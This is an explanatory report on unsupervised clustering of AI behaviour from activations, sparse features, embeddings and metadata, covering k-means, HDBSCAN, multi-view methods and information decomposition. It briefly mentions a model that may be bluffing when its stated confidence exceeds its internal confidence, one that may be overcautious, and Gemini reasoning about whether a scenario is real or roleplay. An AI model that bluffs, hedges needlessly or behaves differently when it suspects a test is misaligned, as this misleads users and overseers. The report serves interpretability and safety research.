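# Unsupervised discovery of behavioural clusters in AI systems from several kinds of data

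## What is grouped, and from which records

Cluster analysis, or clustering, is a family of statistical methods that sort things into groups of similar members. It is called "unsupervised" when it does this without a predefined list of groups. Scientists have used it on molecular simulations and aircraft flight paths. Researchers who study AI systems use it to look for kinds of behaviour that nobody named in advance, such as a recurring type of mistake or two different internal routes to the same answer. An AI system leaves several kinds of record of what it does, and clustering can use more than one of them at once.

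### One answer, three records

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, put 300 ambiguous questions to the language model Qwen3-8B and collected 500 different answers to each. One of their example prompts asks who sang the song "If god was one of us". Each answer can provide three kinds of record. The first is its wording. The second is the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing the answer, which anyone who can run the model can save. The third is metadata: the model version, the randomness setting, the length of the answer, the time it took and any tools the model called. Cho and colleagues clustered on the text and the internal computation, but did not use this kind of metadata.

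Each kind of record is a source, or view. In this report, data are "multimodal" if they include several kinds of record about the same case, so plain chat logs can be multimodal if they come with activations and timings. Most writing about AI uses the word for text combined with images or sound.

**Activations.** A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An answer of 40 tokens has 40 lists per layer, so an analyst who wants one list per answer must choose a layer and then pick some tokens or average over them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that moves through a maze drawn in text. It uses activations from layers 7, 15 and 23, and takes the last three tokens before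 each move to represent the model's state after its reasoning.

**Sparse features.** A single activation is usually hard to interpret because networks use the same numbers to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry gives the strength of one sparse feature, which is a learned direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing the activations, while a transcoder learns them by reproducing what one block of the model computes from its input.

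An **attribution** estimates how much a feature affects the answer, since a feature can be strongly active and have no effect. Cho and colleagues multiply the feature's strength h by the slope of the output score with respect to it, h × ∂ℓ/∂h, where ℓ is the model's raw score for the token it wrote, minus the average score over the whole vocabulary. A feature with strength 2 and slope 0.3 gets 0.6, while an equally strong feature with slope 0 gets 0. They then average over the tokens of the answer. Because the method extrapolates from a local slope, the estimate may differ from the effect of switching the feature off.

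**Embeddings.** An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model, usually not the one being studied, assigns to a whole text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Computing an embedding requires only the transcript, whereas activations and attributions require access to the internals of the model being studied.

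Metadata are more varied, including counts, durations and labels such as tool names, and putting them on the same scale as the other sources is a separate problem.

### What counts as one case

Before any grouping the analyst has to decide what the groups will contain.

| Case | What a cluster of such cases is |
|---|---|
| Token | places in text that the network processes alike |
| Answer | one way of responding, among several |
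| Agent run | attempts at tasks that went alike |
| Question | questions that the model handles alike |
| Model | systems that behave alike |

The same data often allow more than one choice of what to group. Okcu and colleagues analysed 200 runs through their maze, which contain 3,194 moves. A researcher could cluster either the runs or the moves, and clustering the moves would allow one run to contribute to several clusters.

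Clusters of answers are easy to confuse with clusters of questions. A cluster among the 500 answers about the song is one way Qwen3-8B responds to that prompt, while a cluster among the 300 questions would be a set of prompts that the model processes similarly. Finding one kind of cluster doesn't imply that the other exists. For example, a model could respond to every question in two sharply different ways even if the questions form no groups. Cho and colleagues also make this distinction. Earlier work had clustered the samples of a dataset to find mechanisms that recur across it, whereas they wanted to find the variety behind a single prompt.

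A method can also group features instead of cases such as answers or runs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model sorts the 50 most influential features for one prompt into "supernodes" of related meaning.

### Two ways to form clusters

The most familiar algorithm is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k initial centres. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its cases, and repeats until no case changes cluster.

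Suppose k-means with k = 2 groups six answers with lengths of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 tokens, starting from badly placed centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the one-token answer stays alone and the other five join the second centre, which moves to their mean, 7.6. The answers of 2 and 3 tokens are now closer to the centre at 1, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 11 and then stop moving. On harder data, the result can depend on the starting centres, so analysts usually run k-means several times.

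We now add a seventh answer of 100 tokens. With k = 2, the grouping with the smallest total squared distance to the centres puts that answer in a cluster by itself and the other six together, so the short and medium answers are no longer separated.

McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, object that k-means requires the number of clusters, k, in advance, forces every case into a cluster, and assumes that clusters are roughly bell-shaped clouds. They call a method that must place every case "partitioning" and reserve "clustering" for methods that may leave cases out. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, had already warned that partitioning methods "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like".

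The alternative that McInnes and Healy favour is HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander. It treats clusters as crowded regions with sparse regions between them. The documentation of the hdbscan software library sets out five steps:

1. For each case, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, the "core distance". (This k counts neighbours and has nothing to do with the k of k-means.) Then replace the distance between any two cases a and b with max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}. Isolated cases move further from everything, while crowded cases stay where they were.
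2. Join all the cases with the set of links that has the smallest total length.
3. Remove the links from the longest down, and record how the collection falls apart into smaller and smaller pieces.
4. Set a minimum cluster size. If a piece below that size breaks off, treat its members as dropouts from a cluster that carries on. Only a break into two pieces of sufficient size counts as a split.
5. Keep the clusters that last. With λ = 1/distance, the stability of a cluster is the sum, over its members, of the λ at which the member leaves minus the λ at which the cluster formed. A cluster stays whole if its stability exceeds the combined stability of the clusters it splits into.

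For the seven answers, HDBSCAN is run with core distances measured to the second-nearest neighbour and a minimum cluster size of three. The 100-token answer has a core distance of 89 and drops out first. The other six split into two trios at distance 7, the gap between 3 and 10, and each trio stays intact down to distance 2. Each trio has a stability of 3 × (1/2 − 1/7), or about 1.07, so their total stability is 2.14, compared with roughly 0.87 for the undivided collection. HDBSCAN therefore returns the short answers and the medium answers as two clusters, and the software labels the 100-token answer −1 because it belongs to neither.

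Calling these leftover cases "noise", usually with the label −1, means only that they belong to none of the clusters the algorithm kept under the chosen settings. The term can mislead, because the worst failure in an audit of an AI system may well be one of these cases.

### Scoring the fit

To see how well each case suits its cluster, Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette. Let a be the average distance from a case to the other members of its own cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

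s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score runs from −1 to 1. For the three-token answer above, a is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and b is (7 + 8 + 9)/3 = 8, so s = 6.5/8, or 0.81. A case alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention.

The clusters in Rousseeuw's own data are less distinct. Students in a political science class rated how different twelve countries were from one another. An algorithm similar to k-means, set to find two clusters, put India with China, Cuba, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. India's average distance is 5.96 to those four countries and 5.69 to the other seven, so it is slightly closer to the cluster it is not in, and its silhouette is −0.04. With three clusters, India joins Brazil and Zaire, and the average silhouette over all twelve countries rises from 0.28 to 0.33, the highest for any number of clusters from 2 to 12. Rousseeuw suggested choosing the number of clusters that gives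 the highest average silhouette, which suits compact, round clusters but can give the wrong number for others.

### What clustering is not

In classification, the categories are set beforehand and the analyst has labelled examples. Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to read from a model's activations whether it held the key to a locked door in its maze. They knew the correct answer for every move, so they could measure accuracy. On maze states kept out of training, it was 100% before the model reasoned and 89.5% after. Clustering has no known labels to check against, and is useful earlier, when nobody yet knows which categories to label. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring AI agents, argues that examining behaviour without preset categories shows what to look for, and that ordinary supervised evaluation remains necessary alongside it.

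Anomaly detection looks for cases that are unlike the rest. A fault that appears in a third of all runs is not an anomaly, but it may form a very clear cluster. The points HDBSCAN leaves unclustered resemble anomalies, but they don't necessarily have anything in common with one another.

Sparse autoencoders find feature directions instead of clusters. Many features can be active in one answer, each to its own degree, whereas K-means and HDBSCAN place an answer in at most one cluster.

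### No clusters without a distance

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a language model to group three answers about the capital of France: "I guess Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is the capital city of France" and "The capital of France is Berlin". The instructions are to ignore hedging and group by core meaning, so the two Paris answers belong together and the Berlin answer is separate. Someone studying how confident a model sounds could just as correctly separate the guess from the two flat assertions.

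Even a careful definition of similarity can leave some cases unclear. The medical study *Calibrated?* (2026) instructs its language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or the same drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These rules conflict when two answers recommend different drugs of the same class. The study accepts some imprecision, arguing that its measure of uncertainty needs a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one.

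Methods that compute similarity still require a choice about how to group, but it is made through the distance measure and settings. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), the first ungrouped answer becomes a seed, and every remaining answer whose cosine similarity to it reaches a threshold joins its cluster. Raising the threshold breaks up the clusters. Processing the answers in a different order changes the seeds and may change the groups. A dataset therefore has no single set of clusters independent of these choices.

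### An early instance

Clustering of activations is older than today's language models. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small network to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. He gave each word an arbitrary code, so word order was the only evidence of grammar in the input. After training, he saved the network's 150 internal activations for each of the 27,354 word occurrences, averaged them into one list per word, and joined similar words step by step into a tree. Verbs formed one large branch and nouns another. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals.

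Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had clustered the activations of a network of Elman's design before Elman published his own analysis. In a footnote to his paper, Elman records Tony Plate's objection that the averaging could create the classes by itself. Nouns tend to follow similar words, so their average activations would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore repeated the analysis with each occurrence of a word as a separate case. He reported that the tree was the same, with finer branches at the ends, and that no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch.

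*Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* tried many ways of measuring similarity between the network's activations and got much the same groups from all of them. The comparison also suggests that the groups were already implicit in the statistics of the word sequences. A tree of nouns and verbs may therefore reflect the sentences more than anything the network learned from them.

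## Groups that no single source shows

Elman found groups of nouns and verbs in a single source, his network's activations. Combining several sources takes more work, which is worthwhile if it reveals groups that no single source shows. Whether a group is hidden in this way depends on what counts as a source showing it.

### Visible alone and visible together

Checking whether a clustering finds a group G of cases requires a clustering method, with its distance and settings, and a rule for when a cluster matches G. One simple rule is that the number of cases in both the cluster and G, divided by the number in either, must be at least 0.8. A cluster of 110 answers that contains 90 members of a group of 100 scores 90/120, or 0.75, so it does not match.

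A group G is visible in a source if the method returns a matching cluster when run on that source alone. G is **jointly visible** if the method returns a matching cluster when run on the combined sources but not when run on any one of them alone.

By this definition, a group can be hidden only because the analyst chose a poor distance. A stricter test uses information theory. If a fraction p of the cases belongs to G, the uncertainty about membership is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when half the cases belong and 0 when all or none do. The mutual information between a source and G is the average number of bits of this uncertainty that knowing the source removes. If it is 0, members and non-members look the same in that source, and no method can find G there except by luck. If it is above 0 and a method still doesn't find G, the signal may be too weak or the method unsuitable.

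A group can show up only when sources are combined because several sources each contain weak evidence of it, because the sources divide the cases differently, or because the group is defined by a relation between the sources.

### Weak signals that add up

Suppose two equally common kinds of answer differ in length and in a score computed from the activations. On each measure, both kinds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 1.8 apart. Two such curves form a single hump unless their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so neither measure alone has two humps. Plotted together, the two measures do have two humps, because the centres are √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.55 apart. A cut halfway between the means puts 18% of the answers in the wrong group with one measure and 10% with both.

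This calculation assumes that the noise in the two measures is unrelated within each kind of answer. If the noise is correlated at 0.5, the effective distance falls to 2.08, which is barely enough for two humps. If one measure is a copy of the other, the distance stays at 1.8. For example, answer length and response time tend to rise together, so adding response time to answer length may contribute little.

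A second source can also show which direction in the first source's data separates two groups. Suppose each answer has 4,000 activations, all with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and two kinds of answer differ on average by 5 along a single direction. Two answers of the same kind are then typically √8000 = 89.4 apart, and two of different kinds √8025 = 89.6, so an algorithm that compares whole lists of activations will hardly distinguish the two kinds. Along that single direction, the distances are 1.4 and 5.2.

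Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-View Clustering via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, proved that a second source can supply that direction. Their method measures how each number in one source varies with each number in the other. Noise that is uncorrelated between the sources averages out, leaving the variation that comes from differences between the cluster means. The method then clusters the cases using only the directions in which those differences lie. The clusters have to be well separated in only one of the two sources. Chaudhuri and colleagues stress that they could not have obtained this guarantee by running earlier algorithms on the two sources joined together.

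The number of cases required grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is a problem for a dataset with 500 answers and 4,000 activations. The experiments used Wikipedia articles and recordings of speakers, not data from AI systems.

### Sources that split the cases differently

Duan (2019) points out in *Latent Simplex Position Model* that the term "multi-view clustering" has two meanings. Some methods look for one consensus grouping that all the sources support. Others assume that different sources produce different groupings and try to recover each of them.

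If the groupings differ, an analyst can cross them by putting together the items that share a cluster in both. For example, 300 answers might fall into three meanings according to their wording and two internal routes according to their activations, with 50 answers in each combination. Each set of 50 lies inside a wording cluster of 100 and an activation cluster of 150, so its overlap is 0.5 with the first and 0.33 with the second. Crossing the groupings isolates each set, which neither source shows alone. Cho and colleagues crossed meaning and mechanism in this way, and a later section covers their results.

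Any two groupings can be crossed, even if they are unrelated. Three sources with five clusters each give 125 combinations, so 500 answers would average four per combination. A combination is interesting if it holds many more or many fewer answers than expected, or if its members behave differently in some other way.

Duan models the sources as drawing their groupings from a small set of candidates. Sources with the same pattern share a candidate, and each of the others has its own. In one simulation with ten sources, only two contained any clusters. The model gave the other eight zero weight and averaged those two, which recovered three clusters. Dropping sources that show no structure is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would also drop a pair of sources that form a pattern only when combined. For example, one score might follow a bell curve while a second equals the first in half the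 cases and its negative in the other half. Each score alone has a single hump, but plotting one against the other produces an X.

### A group defined by a relation

In an invented example, an analyst labels 400 of a model's answers by whether the stated confidence was high or low, and by whether a classifier applied to the model's activations detected high or low internal confidence. Each of the four combinations contains 100 answers. The analyst then checks which answers are wrong.

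| | Internal confidence high | Internal confidence low | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is sure | 10 wrong of 100 | 40 wrong of 100 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Says it is unsure | 40 wrong of 100 | 10 wrong of 100 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Both | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

The error rate is 40% where stated and internal confidence disagree and 10% where they agree. An analyst with only one of the two sources would find a 25% error rate at both high and low confidence, and might conclude that confidence is unrelated to error.

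Half of the 400 answers are in the disagreeing group, so the uncertainty about membership is 1 bit. Of the 200 "sure" answers, 100 disagree with the internal score and 100 agree with it, so stated confidence alone gives 0 bits of information about disagreement. By the same count, the internal score alone also gives 0 bits. Together, the two identify exactly which answers disagree, so they give the full 1 bit.

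Clustering the two sources together would not find the disagreeing answers as a group. Half the answers are "sure", half have high internal confidence, and a quarter are both, as independence predicts (½ × ½ = ¼). If we code "sure" and "high" as +1 and their opposites as −1, the answers form four equal piles at the corners of a square. The disagreeing answers are at two opposite corners, and nothing in the arrangement favours joining them.

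K-means with two clusters would join neighbouring corners of the square rather than opposite ones, because it minimises the total squared distance between answers and their cluster centres. If it joins neighbouring corners, every answer is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, for a total of 400. If it joins opposite corners, both centres fall in the middle of the square and the total is 800. The algorithm therefore separates "sure" from "unsure", or "high" from "low", and a single source would have shown either split. With four clusters it returns the four corners but does not show which of them belong together.

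The errors show which of the three ways to sort the four corners into two pairs is right. Two of them give an error rate of 25% in both pairs, while the third gives 10% in one pair and 40% in the other. With 200 answers in each pair, that gap of 30 percentage points is more than seven times its standard error. A later section explains permutation tests, which handle cases where the gap is less obvious. The errors alone wouldn't show the group either, because they include 80 of the 200 disagreeing answers and 20 of the other 200.

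Finding this group still takes some human judgement, because someone has to check the answers. The "disagreement" group may also be two groups with different causes, even if their error rates are equal. A model that sounds sure while its internal confidence is low may be bluffing, and one that hedges while its internal confidence is high may have learned to be too cautious.

An analyst who already suspects disagreement can multiply the two ±1 codes to get a new column that is −1 wherever they disagree. Clustering that column finds the group. But 1,000 yes-or-no columns have 499,500 such pairwise products, and the product of any two independent, evenly split columns also forms two perfect clusters. Those clusters are meaningful only if they also differ on some further observation.

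The disagreeing answers are easier to find when the sources are related. If the counts change to 160 answers in each agreeing combination and 40 in each disagreeing one, each source alone still carries 0 bits about disagreement, because 40 of every 200 answers disagree whichever value that source takes. But the two disagreeing combinations are now smaller than the other two, so they stand out without any information about errors.

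### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, give a general vocabulary for such cases. They divide the information that two sources provide about a target into parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the two together. Their standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Disagreement between two kinds of confidence is the same function, because they disagree when exactly one of them is high.

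For a target S and sources R₁ and R₂, the parts add up as follows:

- I(S; R₁) = redundant + unique to R₁
- I(S; R₂) = redundant + unique to R₂
- I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundant + unique to R₁ + unique to R₂ + synergistic

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, which an analyst can estimate from data. That leaves three equations with four unknowns, so one of the parts must be defined separately. Williams and Beer define redundant information by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each outcome of the target, then averaging over the outcomes. The other parts follow by subtraction.

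In one of their examples the target has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. R₁ reveals whether the outcome is 2, and R₂ reveals whether it is 1. When the answer is no, either source narrows three possibilities to two, and the redundant part is log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or 0.585 bits. Each source also has 1/3 bit of unique information. The remaining 1/3 bit is synergistic, because only someone with both sources can recognise outcome 0. An older measure, interaction information, equals synergy minus redundancy in this setting. Here it would be about −0.25 bits, and a negative amount of information has no obvious meaning.

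If disagreement is the target for the 400 answers, the redundant and unique parts are 0 and the synergistic part is 1 bit. With error as the target, the sources together provide only about 0.09 bits, all of it synergistic, because a 40% error rate still leaves most individual answers uncertain.

The definition of redundancy is open to dispute. Suppose the target is the exact corner of the square, which takes 2 bits to specify. Stated confidence supplies one bit and internal confidence the other, so one would expect both bits to count as unique information. The rule of Williams and Beer instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because it compares only amounts of information, and both sources provide the same amount about every corner. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposes a different measure of redundancy for the same four-part scheme. The result for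 disagreement doesn't depend on which measure is used, because redundancy can't exceed the information a single source provides, which is 0 in that case.

Each part of the decomposition is defined relative to a chosen target, and this is a more serious obstacle to discovery. Williams and Beer note that the amounts generally change if a different variable is the target. In clustering, the target is the group nobody has found yet. The decomposition can therefore describe a candidate group or help to analyse errors, but it doesn't indicate which candidate to examine.

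### What classical multi-view methods assume

The classical methods for several sources come from a different problem, classification with few labelled examples. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified university web pages using two sources for each page, the words on it and the words in the links pointing to it. A link with the text "my advisor" suggests that the page it points to belongs to a professor, and the words on that page can then help train a classifier based on page text.

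The method rests on two premises:

1. **Sufficiency.** Each source is enough to determine the correct class. If f₁ and f₂ are the correct rules for the two sources, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every case that can occur. Cases on which the correct rules disagree have probability zero.
2. **Conditional independence.** Once the class is known, one source gives no further clue about the other. The words on a professor's page, for instance, don't depend on the words other people use to link to it.

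The second premise ensures that each source adds information the other lacks. Blum and Mitchell observe that if the two were always identical, unlabelled cases might give no useful information. They call the premise "somewhat plausible" for web pages, because different people write the page and the link, but add that their own theorem casts doubt on it. Under this premise, unlabelled data leave only four possible rules: the correct one, its reverse, and the two that put every page in the same class. Any slightly useful initial guess is then enough to reach arbitrarily high accuracy, which seems implausible for real web pages.

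Clustering researchers adopted both premises but dropped the labels. *A Survey on Multi-View Clustering* (Chao, Sun and Bi, 2017) defines the field as a search for consistent clusterings across sources. Chaudhuri and colleagues weakened the premises considerably, so that the sources need only be uncorrelated within each cluster, and the clusters need to be well separated in only one source. But they added a requirement that the sources be correlated overall. For k clusters, the matrix of covariances between the sources must have rank k − 1, so that it captures every direction along which the cluster means differ.

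Disagreement in the confidence example breaks all of these premises:

| Premise | Disagreement between stated and internal confidence |
|---|---|
| Each source determines the group | Each source carries 0 bits about it |
| The sources are independent, or at least uncorrelated, within the group | Among disagreeing answers, "sure" always goes with "low" and "unsure" with "high" |
| The sources are correlated overall | Their covariance is (100 − 100 − 100 + 100)/400 = 0 |

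Blum and Mitchell also represent their assumptions as a network. Each value of either source is a point, and each observed case links a value of one source to a value of the other. Under sufficiency, all linked points must belong to the same class. Among the 400 answers, "sure" and "unsure" each link to both "high" and "low", so all four points are connected and all 400 answers would have to form a single class.

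### Why rewarding agreement hides relational groups

There is a good reason to reward agreement between sources when their mistakes are independent. Scheffer's *Multi-view Learning and Link Farm Discovery* gives a short proof for two clusters. Suppose two clusterings, one from each source, misplace a case with independent probabilities e₁ and e₂, both at most one half. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). Subtracting e₁ leaves e₂(1 − 2e₁), which can't be negative, and the same argument works for e₂. The disagreement rate is therefore at least as high as either clustering's error rate. With error rates of 20% and 30%, for example, the two disagree on 38% of cases.

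An analyst who has no labels to count errors with can still count disagreements between the clusterings from two sources, and reducing these lowers the upper bound on the errors. Scheffer's method therefore maximises how well the clusters fit each source, minus a penalty for disagreement between the clusterings. The proof assumes that both clusterings are estimates of the same true groups. If the group of interest is the set of cases on which the sources disagree, the penalty favours removing the disagreements that define it.

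*Spectral Clustering with Two Views* (de Sa, 2005) divides the same sort of network, with a line for each case, into two balanced parts by cutting as few lines as possible. For the 400 answers, grouping "sure" with "high" and "unsure" with "low" cuts 200 lines, and so does grouping "sure" with "low" and "unsure" with "high". The two divisions are equally good by this measure, and neither isolates the disagreeing answers as a group.

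De Sa also shows where rewarding agreement helps. In a small artificial problem with eight points, she gradually strengthened the similarity between points of different clusters. Clustering on the joined sources began to misplace a point at a strength of 0.05, while minimising disagreement grouped the points correctly until 0.92. The advantage disappeared on real university web pages in six classes. The joined sources scored 1.64 and minimising disagreement scored 1.66, on an error measure that is 0 for perfect clusters and about 2.2 for uninformative ones. Minimising disagreement did better when half the pages lacked one of the sources, most clearly for pages with only their own text (1.66 against 1.90), but also for pages with only link text (1.95 against 2.04). The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the data even when the sources share their groups.

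Contrastive learning applies the idea of agreement to neural networks by training them to give matching representations to two sources of the same case, such as a picture and its caption, and different representations to sources of different cases. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) traces the method's success to an assumption called multi-view redundancy, that once one source is known, the other adds almost nothing about the target. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) proves that under this assumption, training the sources to match captures only redundant information. The assumption fails when the target is disagreement between the sources, because one source alone gives no information about it.

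Newer methods try to keep the rest. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* separates shared from unique information but doesn't target synergy. The method in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* targets all three. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of the field, it preserves them in theory if the networks are expressive enough, the training reaches its optimum, and the altered copies of each case used in training keep the target unchanged. The last condition is hard to meet in open-ended discovery. The seemingly harmless rewording of "I'm sure" as "I think so" turns an agreeing answer into a disagreeing one, and someone who doesn't yet know that disagreement matters can't know to avoid it.

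### Three descriptions of the same transcripts

These proofs and experiments concern web pages, speakers and general multimodal data. There is less evidence from AI systems' own records. In a short exploratory project in 2026, researchers split each of 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and its responses.

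A separate large language model (LLM) read one piece of a transcript at a time and listed 10 to 20 notable features, such as "backtracks in reasoning" or "uses emojis". The researchers turned these phrases into embeddings and clustered them separately for user turns, thoughts and responses. An LLM then named each cluster based on 100 randomly chosen phrases. The researchers call this method LLM-driven feature discovery. Each transcript produces many phrases, so it can belong to dozens of clusters.

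Some clusters contained behaviour that might interest safety researchers. In its reasoning, the model considered whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, tracked how many tokens it could still write, and got stuck in loops.

The researchers then tested whether the user features predicted the thought and response features. They trained logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each user feature present, for the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters. They scored these with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted cases that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases found) and equals 1 for perfect prediction.

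Most features were not usefully predictable, and the exceptions were mostly obvious. Responses in Portuguese scored 0.85, and the best predictor was Portuguese in the user's turn. HTTP status codes in responses scored 0.89, predicted partly by references to programming interfaces. Among thoughts, the most predictable feature was estimating someone's age, at 0.78, and the fifth most predictable scored only 0.53.

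Thoughts and responses surely contain some information that the user's turns lack, since the model adds something of its own, and this could explain the low scores. But the scores could also come from weak features. The describing model lists only 10 to 20 features per piece and is told to favour interesting ones, so it may mention a property in one transcript and omit it in the next, which looks like a failed prediction. A list of short phrases also discards most of the user's text, which might have predicted the response quite well.

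F1 can also be low for a useful predictor of a rare feature. If a feature occurs in 1% of transcripts, and a predictor finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, a flagged transcript is 29 times as likely as an average one to have the feature, but the F1 is only 0.42. A logistic regression on separate features also can't represent an exclusive-or, so this test could completely miss a behaviour that occurs whenever exactly one of two user features is present.

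Labelling the responses a second time would help to separate these explanations. If two independent descriptions of the same responses predict each other no better than the user features predict them, the descriptions are too unreliable to support a conclusion. If they predict each other well, and a model given the full user text still fails to predict them, the case for distinct information is much stronger.

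Even if each source held distinct information, that wouldn't show that some groups are visible only when the sources are combined. The project clustered phrases within each source and never grouped the transcripts by all three. To find such groups, someone would have to cluster the transcripts on the combined lists and check that the resulting groups don't appear when each list is used alone.

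## Putting activations, outputs and metadata into one table

The simplest way to combine sources is concatenation, which puts the numbers from every source side by side in one table, with a row for each case. *Divergent Paths* (2026) applies this to AI agents. It joins an embedding of the agent's action at each step to an embedding of the accompanying observation, then clusters the steps from up to 50 runs of the same task.

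To build the table, the analyst must decide how to turn each source into numbers and how much weight to give each source. These decisions can change the clusters a great deal. Once the table exists, k-means or HDBSCAN can run without modification.

### Which layer and which tokens

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer produces about 26 million activations for a 200-token answer, but the table has room for only a few thousand of them.

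A middle layer may be a better choice than the last one, even though the model's output comes from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. The researchers suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the model's training objective. However, their tasks had known right answers, so the best layer for finding unknown behaviour may be different.

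The next choice is which tokens' activations to use. In a model that writes from left to right, a token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. According to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), using the last token is the most common choice for such models. The main alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens.

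*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for reducing a passage to one list of activations. It tested how well a simple classifier could then detect 17 concepts, such as an academic tone or toxicity, in three models. The score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it (0.5 is chance). The best rule averaged 0.780, and using only the last token averaged 0.764. The gap is small partly because every rule scored above 0.90 on six easy concepts. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

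Agarwal used passages from existing datasets. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found a clearer advantage for averaging over text that the model writes itself. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its activations over 128 generated tokens. They checked whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a vision model also represented as similar. The average over the generated tokens matched the images better than any single token did. It scored 0.410, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184. This is some reason to average over only the answer's tokens when clustering answers.

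Averaging activations over tokens can hide brief events. If hesitation raises one activation by 5 standard deviations for 4 of 200 tokens, the average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations. Taking the maximum instead would preserve the size of the rise but not its duration.

### Sparse features as tags

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use sparse features to describe finished texts. They feed each text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest value that each of 65,536 sparse features reaches on any token. For clustering, they convert each value to yes or no, so each feature acts as a tag. A language model labels each feature from ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not.

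The model that reads the text doesn't have to be the one that wrote it, so the method also works on transcripts from systems whose internals we can't access. But the tags therefore describe the text, not the computation that produced it. If a table combines them with an embedding of the same answer, both describe the same text. Jiang and colleagues call their approach "data-centric interpretability" because it studies models through their training data and outputs.

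Jiang and colleagues compare tags using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tags two texts share by the number that appear in either. If two answers have 1,000 tags each and share 500, their similarity is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Counting matching columns instead would give 98.5% agreement across the 65,536 columns, mostly because both answers lack the same tags. Length can still distort Jaccard similarity, since a longer text has more chances to activate each feature. If a short answer has 200 tags and a long one has the same 200 plus 800 more, their similarity is only 0.2.

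The labels let an analyst choose which aspects of a text to cluster on. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. With ordinary embeddings, the solutions were grouped by subject (time and distance, money, and counting objects). When the researchers kept only the 500 tags whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the solutions were grouped by writing style, including one cluster that proceeded with "First" and "Then" and another that mostly used "so" and "since".

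As a check, a language model re-sorted the solutions using only the cluster descriptions. It returned 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions to their original style clusters, compared with a third expected by chance. For the subject clusters, the figures were 42%, 94% and 98%. The styles are recognisable, but two of the subjects are much more distinct. The researchers' interest in reasoning style also guided the search, so it was not completely open.

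In a related search task, the query "model stuck in repetitive loop" returned a text about loops when the search used ordinary embeddings, and a text that repeated the same words when it used the sparse features. The second result is usually more useful for studying behaviour.

Tags can also reveal unexpected relations between sources that neither source shows alone. Jiang and colleagues tagged the prompts and responses in 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open model, and looked for prompt tags and response tags that occurred together unusually often. Tags for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts occurred with a tag for hope in the responses, because answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for maths problems with several parts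 and a named character. The habit partly carried over to coding problems. This search looked for pairs of tags rather than clusters, and both sources were text.

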